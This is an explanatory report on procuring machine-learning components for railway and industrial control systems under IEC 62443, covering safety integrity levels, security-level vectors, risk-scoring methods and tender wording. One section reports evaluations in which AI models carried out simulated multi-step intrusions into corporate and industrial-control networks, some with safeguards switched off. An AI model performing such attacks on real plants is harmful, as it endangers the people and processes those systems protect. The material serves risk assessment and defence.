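# Procuring AI components for safety-critical control systems under security standards

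## What are learned components in control systems, and who buys them?

A control system keeps a physical process, such as the pressure in a vessel or the spacing of trains, within limits chosen by its operator. Engineers have traditionally written the rules it follows. A learned component is a part of a control system whose behaviour comes from training on data instead. Railways, grid companies, water works and chemical producers mostly buy control equipment by tender, in which the buyer publishes its requirements, suppliers bid, and the buyer scores the bids. For protection against attack, these tenders increasingly cite IEC 62443, a family of standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission, and name a security level, one of four grades for the strength of attacker that the equipment must resist. Buyers write these tenders on the assumption that the equipment's designers can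 explain, line by line, why it does what it does, which does not hold for a trained model.

### From the sensor to the control room

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment. *Practical Guidance on Cybersecurity Requirements in Tendering* (2023), written for transport operators by the International Association of Public Transport (UITP), separates OT from office IT by the worst harm a break-in could cause. At worst, a break-in to a payroll system could lose money, leak data or cause a short interruption, while one to a signalling system could wreck rolling stock or cause casualties. According to the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), OT usually stays in use for 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for IT, and operators must often plan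 the outage for a software update days or weeks ahead.

The basic unit of a control system is the control loop. A sensor measures a physical quantity and sends the value to a controller. The controller compares it with a target value, called the set point, and computes a command. An actuator, such as a valve, motor or breaker, carries out the command. The process responds, the sensor measures again, and the loop repeats at intervals ranging from a few milliseconds to a few minutes, depending on the loop.

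Controllers are arranged in layers. The one nearest the equipment is usually a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that runs one machine or one stage of a process. A supervisory system above the PLCs collects their data, shows it to staff and sends down new set points. A single site, such as a refinery, typically uses a distributed control system for this, while a pipeline or railway, whose equipment is far apart, uses a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system. In NIST's rail example, the SCADA system polls each section of line for the state of trains, signals and traction power, and can command a train to stop before it enters a section that is flooded or occupied.

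Chemical works, refineries and nuclear plants add a safety instrumented system with its own sensors, logic, and valves or breakers. It is designed to bring the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a fixed threshold. Designers historically kept it physically separate from the ordinary controls so that a fault in those controls could not disable it, though some newer products let the two communicate.

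Engineers often number the layers using the Purdue model. The table follows *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, issued with agencies from six other countries.

| Purdue level | Equipment | Typical use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Source of data for training |
| 1 | PLCs and other local controllers | Small pre-trained models that spot anomalies, balance loads or help to maintain a safe state |
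| 2 | SCADA, distributed control systems, operator screens | Models that detect early signs of equipment trouble and alert staff |
| 3 | Site-wide systems and data archives | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and AI agents for office work, threat detection |

Most of these uses are advisory. If a maintenance forecast is wrong, someone replaces a part too early or a machine stops unexpectedly. The stakes are higher when a model's output goes straight to an actuator or authorizes a train to move. Models that control actuators directly are not new. *Industrial AI and Its Impact on Automation*, a 2025 position paper from the International Society of Automation (ISA), dates the use of neural networks in control systems to the 1980s.

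### What training produces

A conventional PLC program is a list of conditions and actions, and an engineer can point to the line that closes a given valve. A machine-learning model is a formula with many adjustable values, called parameters. Training runs examples through the formula, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, repeating these steps many thousands of times. The result is a file of numbers plus the software that evaluates the formula. The model is frozen once the supplier stops adjusting the numbers and releases the file.

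A learned component's behaviour comes from all the numbers in its file together, and no single entry corresponds to a rule such as "if a person is on the track, report an obstacle". ISA calls machine-learning systems, especially large models, "essentially black boxes" and says the methods for testing them are complex and incomplete.

Two kinds of learned component matter most for safety. The first is a perception model, which turns sensor data into a statement about the world. UITP describes a metro with tunnels that the public can enter but staff cannot safely patrol, where operators check camera pictures before they authorise a train to proceed. UITP classes those cameras as safety-critical OT assets. A trained model could read the pictures and report whether the track is clear, either alongside the operator or in the operator's place. This report calls it the tunnel-camera model.

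A model that watches the track for a driverless train has at least two tasks. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (2025) divides a driver's watch over the track into separate functions and treats two as central: object detection, which is noticing that something is there, and obstacle categorisation, which is deciding whether it matters. A false alarm delays the service, but a model that wrongly reports a clear track can send the train towards a person.

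The same UITP guidance assigns cameras on advertising displays that profile passers-by to an IT network. Cameras over station tracks can be classed either way, because if they fail the operator can send staff with radios to look. So the class of a camera, and presumably of a model that processes its images, depends on the consequences of a wrong or missing picture and on whether anyone can check another way.

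A learned controller is a trained model that chooses control actions. In a chemical plant, for example, it might set the valve positions and pump speeds that hold a reaction vessel's pressure and temperature, a job previously done by a fixed control formula or an experienced operator. The supplier of this plant controller might train it on records of past operation, or by trial and error in a simulator that scores each outcome, a method called reinforcement learning.

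The tunnel-camera model computes $y = f_\theta(x)$, where $x$ is a picture and $y$ is "clear" or "not clear". The plant controller computes $u_t = \pi_\theta(m_t)$, where $m_t$ is the set of measurements at time $t$ and $u_t$ is the command. In both, $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The controller's mistakes are harder to study because each command affects the next measurements, $m_{t+1}$. An engineer can learn a good deal about the camera model by running it on recorded pictures, since whether someone is standing in the tunnel has little to do with what the model reported a minute earlier. In the plant, small errors can add up and carry the vessel into conditions absent from the training data, and old records cannot show how the plant would have responded to commands that nobody gave. Testing the controller therefore takes a simulator or the plant itself.

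### Failure, attack and the integrity levels

IEC's overview of its standard IEC 61508 (IEC, 2022) defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk. Functional safety is the part that depends on a system operating correctly in response to its inputs. The unit of analysis is the safety function, a specific action that must happen to prevent a specific harm. In IEC's example, when the pressure in a vessel rises to 2.6 bar, a valve must open within two seconds to keep the vessel from rupturing.

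A risk assessment determines how dependable the function must be, and engineers express the result as a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. A SIL applies to a function, not a device, so "SIL 3 camera" is shorthand at best. IEC 61508 limits the rate of dangerous failures per hour for functions that operate continuously or are needed more than once a year. For functions needed once a year or less, it limits the probability that the function fails when needed.

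| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Equivalent average interval | Probability of failure per demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | below 10⁻⁵ | over 11 years | below 10⁻¹ |
| SIL 2 | below 10⁻⁶ | over 110 years | below 10⁻² |
| SIL 3 | below 10⁻⁷ | over 1,100 years | below 10⁻³ |
| SIL 4 | below 10⁻⁸ | over 11,000 years | below 10⁻⁴ |

Railway engineers call the hourly figure a tolerable hazard rate. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railway applications, equates SIL 4 with one failure in 100,000 years, close to the band's strictest limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour. It notes that AI models typically aim for 80 to 99% accuracy, far short of such rates. It also reports that railways use neural networks to predict faults in track circuits and point machines but do not currently use AI to detect obstacles on the rails.

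The gap is real, but the two figures measure different things, and an accuracy figure can mislead in either direction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tunnel-camera model checks the track ten times an hour and that a person is on it at one check in every 1,000 hours. A model that always reported "clear" would be 99.99% accurate and would miss every person. Safety depends on the probability that the model misses a person who is there. If that is 1%, and each miss lets a train through, the dangerous failure rate is 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is just too high for SIL 1. For SIL 4, the model would have to miss fewer than one person in 100,000.

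That calculation applies because the tunnel-camera model is part of the safety function. If it wrongly outputs "clear" and nobody checks, the train goes. The plant controller is different as long as a separate safety function, such as IEC's valve, backs it up. IEC gives that valve SIL 2 with a risk reduction factor of 150, meaning that it cuts the frequency of the harmful event to a 150th. If the ordinary controls let the pressure reach 2.6 bar once in ten years, the vessel ruptures about once in 1,500 years. If a learned controller let that happen once a year, the vessel would rupture about once in 150 years, even with the same valve. The controller's quality therefore still affects the safety calculation, through how often the safety function has to act.

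IEC also separates two causes of dangerous failure. Random hardware failures come from wear, and statistics on identical parts can predict their rate. Systematic failures come from errors in specification, design, software or maintenance, and they recur whenever the same circumstances do. Britain's Health and Safety Executive investigated 34 control-system incidents and attributed 44% of them mainly to the specification, in a study that IEC cites. A frozen model's mistakes are almost all systematic. Two copies of the tunnel-camera model will make the same mistake on the same picture, so a second copy protects against a computer failure but not against the model's own errors.

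Security deals with intentional harm. An attacker can undo functional safety directly. NIST's list of possible incidents includes changed alarm thresholds, false information on operators' screens, and interference with safety systems that could endanger life. SIL figures don't account for such attacks because they describe how often equipment fails by itself. Two independent shutdown channels will rarely fail in the same hour, but one intruder with the right password may switch off both within a minute. NIST warns that even heavily redundant SCADA systems may not withstand a malicious attack.

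Security measures can also endanger the plant, for example when an access control locks out the operator during an emergency. NIST considers any security measure that impairs safety unacceptable. It also counts unpatched software among the greatest vulnerabilities of any system, but each patch to OT needs thorough testing and may require the owner to revalidate the system, so a known vulnerability can stay open for months.

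UITP remarks that because every act of cyber-sabotage arrives as information, OT security aims above all to protect physical operations from information. A perception model complicates that aim because it has to take in information from an uncontrolled place. Someone who can put the right object in front of the tunnel camera may be able to change the model's output without touching a computer. Researchers call an input deliberately altered to do this an adversarial input.

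### Buyer, supplier and integrator

A typical purchase involves three parties. The buyer is the operator or public authority that issues the tender, the supplier makes the component, and the integrator builds it into the control system. CISA further divides the supply side into an AI manufacturer and an OT supplier, and one firm may hold several of these roles. Many buyers have less freedom than a private company in how they buy. According to UITP, most public transport operators fall under public procurement law because they provide essential services. Some buyers get a learned component without asking for one. CISA notes that some OT devices now come with AI built in, and some of these need an internet connection.

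The staff of the company buying the tunnel-camera model know the tunnel best, including how the lighting changes, what maintenance crews leave behind, how often trespassers get in, and what happens to a train that receives a false "clear". They know almost nothing about the model unless the supplier tells them, and CISA lists lack of vendor transparency among the problems of putting AI into OT.

The supplier has the training data, the parameters and the test results. It cannot derive a rule from the parameters any better than the buyer can, but it can say which conditions the data contained and rerun the tests. It usually lacks detailed knowledge of the site. CISA observes that operators may not want vendors to train on their operational data, since the data can reveal trade secrets, and for the plant controller that data is the best available description of the process. ISA describes AI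 systems as the product of decentralised projects, with data collection, training, integration and deployment as separate stages, so a firm that sells a finished model may also have only a partial account of its training data.

The integrator knows which network the model sits on, how quickly its output must arrive, what equipment acts on that output, and which conventional safeguards can override it. The integrator can measure what the installed model does, but often has to take both the model and the description of the site on trust.

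Buyers and suppliers of control systems had trouble understanding each other even before learned components were introduced. UITP found that many transport operators receive systems that are not secure, while many vendors complain that operators' requirements are so vague that a cheap firewall would satisfy them. The security levels of IEC 62443 give the two sides a common scale.

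## How do security levels work?

IEC 62443 defines four security levels (SL), from SL 1, which protects against a careless member of staff, to SL 4, which protects against a well-funded and determined team of attackers. IEC and an ISA committee develop the series jointly, originally for industrial automation, and the energy sector has since adopted it. The series has separate parts for owners, integrators and suppliers, so a tender that cites only "IEC 62443" doesn't specify who has to do what.

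### The parts of the standard

According to IEC's overview of the series, Part 2-1 sets requirements for the owner's security programme, which is mostly policies, procedures and staffing. Part 3-2 covers risk assessment. The assessor divides the control system into zones, which are groups of assets with common security needs, and conduits, which are the controlled channels between zones. The assessor then gives each zone and conduit a target security level.

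Part 2-4 covers the integrator's work during installation and maintenance, and Part 3-3 lists technical requirements for the assembled system at each security level. Two parts apply to the supplier. Part 4-1 covers secure product development, and Part 4-2 lists technical requirements for embedded devices, network devices, host computers and software applications. Part 4-2 requires the development practices of Part 4-1 at every security level. ISASecure, a certification scheme for industrial components, certifies a product only if its supplier also passes the Part 4-1 assessment (Göttel, Kabir-Querrec and colleagues, 2023, *Qualitative Analysis for Validating IEC 62443-4-2 Requirements in DevSecOps*).

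For the tunnel-camera model, the metro operator would use Parts 2-1 and 3-2, the integrator would use Parts 2-4 and 3-3, and the supplier would use Parts 4-1 and 4-2. Under the supplier's two parts, the model would presumably count as a software application.

Parts 3-3 and 4-2 arrange their requirements under seven headings, the foundational requirements:

1. Identification and authentication control: establishing who or what is connecting.
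2. Use control: limiting what each user may do.
3. System integrity: protecting software and data from tampering.
4. Data confidentiality: keeping information from outsiders.
5. Restricted data flow: limiting traffic between zones.
6. Timely response to events: recording and reporting violations.
7. Resource availability: keeping the system running under attack.

### From SL 1 to SL 4

The attacker definitions in the table follow *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (2016) by Braband, an engineer in Siemens's rail business. The counts of component requirements in Part 4-2 come from ISASecure's *The Case for ISA/IEC 62443 Security Level 2 as a Minimum* (2024). The last column shows how one requirement of Part 3-3, authentication of human users, grows with the level.

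| Level | Violation to resist | Attacker's resources, skills and motivation | Component requirements | Login by human users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL 1 | Casual or coincidental | None specified | 50 | Required, but a shared account per role is enough |
| SL 2 | Intentional, by simple means | Few resources, generic skills, low motivation | 93 | A separate account for each person |
| SL 3 | Intentional, by sophisticated means | Moderate resources, skills specific to industrial control, moderate motivation | 116 | A second proof of identity when the login comes over an untrusted network |
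| SL 4 | Intentional, by sophisticated means | Extended resources, skills specific to industrial control, high motivation | 122 | A second proof of identity for every login |

Each level includes everything required at the levels below it. A higher level can add new base requirements, and it can tighten existing ones through enhancements. Suppose four technicians look after the tunnel cameras. At SL 1 they can all share one account, so the log will not show who moved a camera. At SL 2 each technician has an account. SL 3 adds a second proof of identity, such as a one-time code, for a technician who logs in from home, and SL 4 extends this to the console in the equipment room. At every level, login must not hinder emergency actions, so a dispatcher has to be able to stop a train without logging in first.

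Part 3-3's requirements for authenticating devices increase in a similar way but start at SL 2, and at SL 3 each device needs its own identity. ISASecure points out that a system without this check trusts every component, which makes impersonation much easier. In the tunnel, for example, someone could unplug a camera and connect a laptop that sends yesterday's pictures of an empty track.

SL 1 does not address deliberate attack, so ISASecure recommends SL 2 as the minimum for off-the-shelf components. ISASecure has an interest in certification, but its recommendation follows from the definition of SL 1. SL 2 has nearly twice as many requirements as SL 1. For a component supplier, SL 4 adds no new base requirements to SL 3 and only six enhancements, some of which may be expensive, even though the two levels assume very different attackers.

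### Seven numbers, and three uses of them

A zone rarely needs the same protection under all seven headings, so assessors write its level as a vector, with one number per heading in the order of the list above. In IEC's example, SL = (3,3,3,1,2,1,3), the zone needs strong authentication, use control, integrity and availability, but much less confidentiality. A flat "SL 3" means (3,3,3,3,3,3,3), which may demand too much. Braband warns that encrypting all the data in a safety system, where confidentiality often matters little, can complicate testing and maintenance.

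Excluding level 0 (no protection), there are 4⁷ = 16,384 possible vectors, and many pairs cannot be ranked. For example, neither (3,3,3,1,2,1,3) nor (2,2,2,2,2,2,2) is the higher level, because the first is higher in some positions and lower in others. A buyer comparing two products therefore has to check each position.

Three quantities use this notation. SL-T is the target vector from the risk assessment. SL-C is the highest vector a product can reach when correctly installed and configured. SL-A is the vector the installed system achieves at the site. The supplier can vouch for SL-C but has little control over SL-A. For example, a camera gateway with SL-C 3 for authentication falls to SL-A 1 if the integrator has the whole night shift share one account.

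If equipment cannot meet a requirement directly, IEC 62443 allows a compensating countermeasure. According to IEC, this lets owners keep using old equipment for many years. For example, a camera that cannot authenticate itself might get a locked housing and a cable that unauthorized people cannot reach.

Process maturity is a separate scale that describes how well an organisation has established its security processes, whereas a security level describes technical protection. For example, two metros could install identical gateways with identical settings, yet only one might delete the accounts of technicians who leave. Part 2-2 provides a method for rating the two together, and IEC calls the combined rating a protection level.

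### A target for the tunnel cameras

Braband (2017), in *Towards an IT Security Risk Assessment Framework for Railway Automation*, gives basic rules for drawing zones. Every piece of hardware and software belongs to a zone or a conduit, the same requirements apply throughout a zone, and at least one conduit connects the system to its environment. An illustrative layout for the tunnel has four zones:

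- the tunnel zone, with the cameras and their cables, which the public can reach to some degree;
- the analysis zone, a locked room with the computer that runs the model;
- the signalling zone, with the equipment that authorises trains;
- the support zone, with the technicians' laptops and the supplier's remote access.

Conduits carry pictures from the tunnel zone to the analysis zone, a "clear" or "not clear" result from the analysis zone to the signalling zone, and software updates from the support zone to the analysis zone. UITP recommends placing all computers that can exchange data in both directions at the same security level, because an intruder who controls one has a real chance of controlling the others. The link from analysis to signalling should therefore run one way. Otherwise, the model's computer has to meet the full requirements of the signalling zone.

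The next step is to rate the risk. A 2015 draft of Part 3-2 did this by arithmetic. The assessor scored a threat's likelihood $L$ from 1 (remote) to 5 (certain) and its impact $I$ from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical), multiplied them to get the risk $R = L \times I$, and divided by 4, which the draft took as the tolerable risk. The target followed from

$$\text{SL-T} = \min\left\{4,\ \left\lfloor \tfrac{R}{4} - \tfrac{1}{4} \right\rfloor\right\}$$

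where the half-brackets mean rounding down. Take the threat that an intruder replaces live pictures with recorded ones. With invented scores of 5 for impact and 3 ("possible") for likelihood, $R$ is 15, and 3.75 − 0.25 = 3.5 rounds down to SL-T 3. An assessor who thought the attack "likely" would get SL 4, and one who thought it "unlikely" would get SL 2.

### Braband's objection to the arithmetic

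The scores are ranks. They place "likely" above "possible" but don't measure how far above, and Braband objects that multiplying such numbers is meaningless. If the draft had used the letters A to E instead, B × C would have been undefined.

The objection matters in practice because the draft formula can assign different security levels to equal risks. Suppose, for illustration, that each step on both scales represents a tenfold increase. A remote threat with critical impact (1 and 5) then carries the same risk as a possible threat with moderate impact (3 and 3), because 10¹ × 10⁵ equals 10³ × 10³. The formula gives the first a score of 5 and assigns it SL 1, but gives the second a score of 9 and assigns it SL 2. Braband shows that in comparable scoring schemes, two scenarios with the same score can differ in actual risk by a factor of almost a thousand.

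He also objects that the draft did not justify the figure of 4, produced one number where the rest of the series needs seven, and made a security level a measure of risk reduction, although the other parts define it by type of attacker. In 2017 he reported that the draft had failed its vote and that work on Part 3-2 had restarted. He doubts that probability suits the subject at all, because targeted attacks are not random and one newly discovered vulnerability can change the assessment immediately.

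Braband's 2016 method keeps the risk matrix, which security assessors use everywhere, but the assessor places each threat scenario in it by verbal rating, without multiplication. The assessor starts at (1,1,1,1,1,1,1), because safety equipment must at least resist mistakes and foreseeable misuse. For each scenario that lands in an unacceptable field, the assessor raises the level of whichever of the seven headings is too weak, then rates all the scenarios again, since one change can affect several.

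His worked example also applies to the tunnel. Suppose a former technician still knows the shared password and can switch cameras off. Raising authentication and use control to 2 gives (2,2,1,1,1,1,1). If an intruder could also replace the model file, the assessor raises system integrity to 2, finds the risk still too high, and raises it to 3, which gives (2,2,3,1,1,1,1). Two assessors may still disagree at every step, but about a specific scenario and weakness.

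The 2017 paper adds a German railway guideline from 2015 that begins with the attacker. The assessor scores the resources and know-how of a realistic attacker from 2 to 4 and reads a preliminary level from this table:

| | Low resources | Medium resources | Extended resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common know-how | SL 2 | SL 3 | SL 4 |
| System-specific know-how | SL 3 | SL 3 | SL 4 |
| Extended know-how | SL 3 | SL 4 | SL 4 |

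The assessor then subtracts one level if the attacker has to come to the site, if investigators could trace and identify the attacker, or if the attack has little or no effect on safety. The deduction is one level at most, even if all three conditions hold.

For illustration, if the attacker has medium resources and knows the camera system, the preliminary level is SL 3. Anyone tampering with the cameras has to enter the tunnel, so the tunnel zone drops to SL 2. The analysis zone stays at SL 3 because an attacker could reach it from home through the supplier's remote access. Under the guideline, confidentiality and availability stay at 1 and the other five headings take the zone's level, which gives (2,2,2,1,2,2,1) for the tunnel zone and (3,3,3,1,3,3,1) for the analysis zone.

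Braband mentions the criticism that this method concentrates on the attacker and may overlook scenarios, so he checks the result with the risk matrix. In the tunnel, an attacker might flood the network so that no "clear" message arrives and trains stand still all day. Nobody would be hurt, but if the operator cannot accept the outage, the availability level rises to 2 and the analysis zone's final levels are (3,3,3,1,3,3,2).

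### Attackers with AI assistance

The German table calls for a realistic attacker, but which attackers are realistic changes over time. Skill is a large part of the difference between SL 2, where the attacker has generic skills, and SL 3, where the attacker knows industrial control systems. An attacker who can direct a capable AI model may not need generic skills or knowledge of industrial control systems.

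The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks on cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model must complete an attack from start to finish. In April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, a model from the US company Anthropic became the first to complete "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. The same model failed on "Cooling Tower", a range with industrial control equipment, but it got stuck in the IT part, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack operational technology (OT).

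AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported the following month that a newer version of the model completed "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts and "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes "Cooling Tower" as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Both networks were small and undefended, and the model started with a foothold inside.

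AISI then built a harder range, "Zero Energy", without deliberately planting a route for an attack. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would get through. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168. Zero Energy simulates an office and research network without industrial equipment. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the other limits of the test: AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security staff responded to the intrusion, and a router error gave the models more access than AISI intended.

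In the closest test to a real plant, the consultancy Booz Allen set AI models against real controllers, sensors and a robotic arm in its own laboratory. The models met all eight attack objectives, and Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that one run went from the network perimeter to the control zone in just over 16 minutes. Firewalls and segmentation slowed the models, and one controller at first rejected a stop command, but the models often found another route. They paused for human approval before any physical action. These results are Booz Allen's account of its own test and need independent replication.

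Getting into a control system is easier than damaging a plant on purpose. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) draws on the security firm Kaspersky's review of about forty incidents. In one, an intruder at an Israeli food producer used knowledge of refrigeration to hold valves open, so that liquid carbon dioxide flooded and destroyed the compressors. ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water plants, had a function meant to raise chlorine levels, but it only added a block of text to a configuration file. The AISI and Booz Allen results show models acquiring the network skills quickly. They provide less evidence about process engineering, although a model in the Booz Allen test identified a protective relay as safety-critical without any engineering documents.

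Even so, the German table shows how easier access to skill can raise the target security level. An attacker with low resources and common know-how calls for SL 2. If a model gives that attacker system-specific know-how, the target rises to SL 3, even though the attacker's resources and the equipment are unchanged. The guideline already assumes that an attacker with more money than skill can buy the skill, and at $168 a run, that may no longer take much money. An attacker's low motivation also protects a site less when a model does the tedious work.

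Safeguards on commercial models delay this, but probably not for long, because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's supervision. AISI found in 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best models by 6 to 10 months on cyber tasks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) now expects open models to match the Astra models' cyber abilities during 2027.

It is less clear whether the measures listed for each level still stop the kind of attacker that level is defined against. None of these test networks has a published IEC 62443 rating, so the tests cannot show that SL 2 or SL 3 has failed. Booz Allen's models mostly used default passwords and the devices' own protocols. Part 3-3 already deals with default passwords at SL 1, which suggests that much of the models' success came from a low SL-A, even if the products' SL-C was high. Zero Energy is more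 worrying because the models took control even though it had single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators and signed or encrypted internal traffic.

An SL-T therefore goes out of date. Braband notes that railway contracts usually require support for over 25 years, while AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber task a model can reliably complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The NCSC advises organisations to treat risk analyses from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. A buyer who records the assumed attacker and the date beside each SL-T can tell when to repeat the assessment.

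## How does a buyer put a security level into a tender?

A buyer's risk assessment gives it a target security level (SL-T). The buyer must then write that level into an invitation to tender in terms that bidders can price and its own staff can check. For a simpler example without machine learning, suppose a metro operator orders a fleet of trains, each with a door controller, a conventional program that keeps the doors shut while the train is moving.

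Rail is a good sector to follow because operators and governments have published their practice in detail. UITP advises operators and gives two worked examples, a bus information system and a metro signalling system. The Department for Transport's *Guidance on Rail Rolling Stock Procurement Specifications* (2026) covers passenger trains bought in Great Britain. It isn't law, and buyers may depart from it if they record their reasons. Europe's Rail (EU-Rail), an EU partnership with the rail industry, publishes cybersecurity specifications for rail automation, which reached version 1.1 in March 2026. One of them, *Security Program Requirements* (2026), lists the duties of railways and their suppliers.

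### Who sets the level?

In UITP's approach, the buyer first checks whether the purchase contains software or firmware. Rails and sleepers don't, so their tenders need no cybersecurity requirements. For products that do, the buyer decides whether they will join an office IT, OT, safety-critical or untrusted network. The door controller belongs on the safety-critical network. The buyer then prepares an initial risk assessment, with a table showing every connection to other systems, the direction in which data flows, and which connections are forbidden, such as one from the passenger Wi-Fi to the doors.

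In this assessment UITP treats accidents and attacks differently. Large groups of staff make mistakes at fairly predictable rates, so the risk of a mistake is its consequence multiplied by its likelihood. For deliberate attacks UITP uses

$$\text{Risk} = f(\text{consequence},\ \text{intent},\ \text{capability},\ \text{opportunity})$$

Intent runs from 0 to 1. Capability is the attacker's tools, people and other resources, and opportunity is the attack paths that the defences leave open. Most operators set intent to 1, because attackers can change their minds much faster than they can acquire skills. The buyer can't influence intent or capability, so the tender can only limit opportunity. Any path still open in the delivered system should require at least as much capability as the attackers of concern have.

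UITP wants the security level to remain sufficient until the next chance for a major upgrade, often three to five years away. A forecast that far ahead is now very uncertain, because at the pace AISI estimated, the length of cyber tasks that AI models can complete would double seven or eight times in three years.

The Department for Transport requires the buyer to share its initial risk assessment with bidders but lets it choose whether to set a target level. Either way, every bid must propose a level for the train. If the buyer sets a target level, the supplier proposes how to reach it in each subsystem, and the buyer may fix the level of particular subsystems itself. The operator in the example could ask for SL 2 across the train and SL 3 for the doors and brakes. After the contract is signed, the supplier assesses every subsystem and zone in detail. Where any of them achieves a lower level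 than the train's overall level, the supplier must justify the gap and show what alternatives are on the market.

Leaving the level to bidders makes sense when the buyer lacks expertise or suspects that bidders can offer better security than it expects, but it makes the bids harder to compare. A bidder offering SL 2 will probably undercut one offering SL 3, and unless the scoring rules already value the difference, the buyer has to decide what it is worth after seeing the prices. The buyer can avoid this by stating a minimum level in the tender.

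EU-Rail aims to settle most of the question for the whole sector. Its package includes a description of a reference system, an initial risk assessment, a catalogue of threats and detailed requirements for components. The *Secure Component Specification* (2026) follows the form that Part 3-2 sets for security requirements, and EU-Rail intends it as a candidate for a certification scheme. According to EU-Rail's explanatory note, *Cybersecurity specifications*, industry and operators have endorsed the package, and EU-Rail expects it to reduce each operator's own security requirements to a minimum.

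Suppliers could then build one product for many railways, but a flaw in that product could affect many of them. EU-Rail partly addresses this by telling railways to buy from several vendors and choose technically dissimilar components, so that they can replace a vulnerable design with a different one.

### One level for every system

UITP reported in 2023 that metro operators had recently begun to specify a single security level for all trackside and onboard systems, instead of working out a level for each zone. It attributed a trend towards SL 3 to ransomware attacks by criminal groups, many of them protected or sponsored by states. It did not say how many operators specify a single level.

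A single security level for the whole system is easy to write into a tender and hard to misread. It also suits a network where every computer can connect to every other. But it makes passenger displays meet the same requirements as brakes, and Part 4-2 has more than twice as many component requirements at SL 3 as at SL 1. UITP itself thinks that a minimal SL 1 system may be good enough for video surveillance in a station, though not for signalling.

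A high uniform level can also shrink the field of bidders. Neacsu reports in *Westermo Viper-3000 gains IEC 62443-4-2 SL2 certification for rail networks* that Westermo, an equipment maker, has a Part 4-2 certificate at SL 2 for a range of network switches designed for trains. That certificate would not be enough for a tender that demanded SL 3 everywhere. UITP cites research that found obstacles to competition in European cybersecurity tenders, so buyers can't assume that many other bidders will remain. Dividing the network so that the displays cannot send anything to the doors is often the better use of the money. The British arrangement, an overall level with justified exceptions, allows for that.

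### Controls or outcomes

A tender can prescribe a control, such as "fit a hardware gateway that lets data flow only from the door network to the passenger network", or an outcome, such as "nobody on the passenger network can send a command to the doors". An inspector can check in minutes whether the gateway is there, but because the buyer chose it, the buyer is to blame if it turns out to be the wrong solution or goes out of date. If the tender prescribes the outcome, the supplier can choose a better or cheaper solution, but no test can prove that nobody will ever get through.

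A security level is defined by an outcome, resistance to a certain kind of attacker, and a supplier meets it by implementing a list of technical requirements. The list makes the level useful in a tender, but implementing it doesn't guarantee that the system will resist that attacker.

UITP gives sample outcomes. For office systems, staff should be able to recover from any outage within two calendar days. For OT, protections that an attacker cannot hack, such as analogue signalling and track circuits, should ideally prevent casualties and serious damage. Where that is impractical, one-way gateways and controls on removable media should be strong enough that only a deliberately cooperating insider remains a threat. This last example prescribes equipment as well as an outcome, which is common in practice.

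The Department for Transport mostly asks suppliers to propose how they will monitor, contain and recover from attacks. It sets specific requirements where a vague answer would be useless later. Suppliers must use multi-factor login for remote access unless the buyer approves an exception, and must give at least five years' notice before support for any software ends. EU-Rail prescribes far more. For example, components must use lists of permitted software, because EU-Rail considers virus scanners unworkable in operational technology. It prescribes more partly because equipment from different makers has to use the same central services for certificates, logs and updates, which it can't do if each maker picks its own methods.

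The worst way to specify security is as a vague outcome that a cheap firewall can satisfy. UITP points out that this puts bidders who priced proper protection at a disadvantage, and that the buyer may later pay for design changes and the resulting litigation. It recommends that buyers say which requirements are mandatory and which are optional, make compliance with the relevant standards a condition of entry, and award points for project-specific security features. Before comparing prices, the buyer should also "equalise" the offers by checking that every bidder has costed the same requirements.

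### "Or equivalent"

Directive 2014/25/EU, which covers utilities and transport operators in the EU, allows technical specifications as performance or functional requirements, references to standards, or a mixture. A reference to a standard must include the words "or equivalent". The buyer cannot reject a bid for not meeting the standard if the bidder proves that its solution satisfies the requirement in an equivalent way.

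In the UK, section 56 of the Procurement Act 2023 favours outcomes more strongly. Tender documents may not describe a design where they could appropriately describe performance or function, and a buyer who cites a UK standard must also accept an equivalent from elsewhere. The Department for Transport requires the supplier to demonstrate both functional and assurance equivalence. A bidder whose door controller follows a different standard would therefore have to show that it has the same protections and that they have been checked just as rigorously. Because IEC 62443 itemises its requirements, the buyer can compare the two standards line by line.

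Railway buyers also have to decide which standard to name. TS 50701, from the European standards body CENELEC, applies IEC 62443 to railways and ties it to their safety process. UITP recommended it in 2023 as the main source for writing tenders. The catalogue entry for the edition then in print, *CLC/TS 50701:2021*, now lists it as withdrawn. A 2023 edition has replaced it, so a clause copied from an old tender may cite the withdrawn one.

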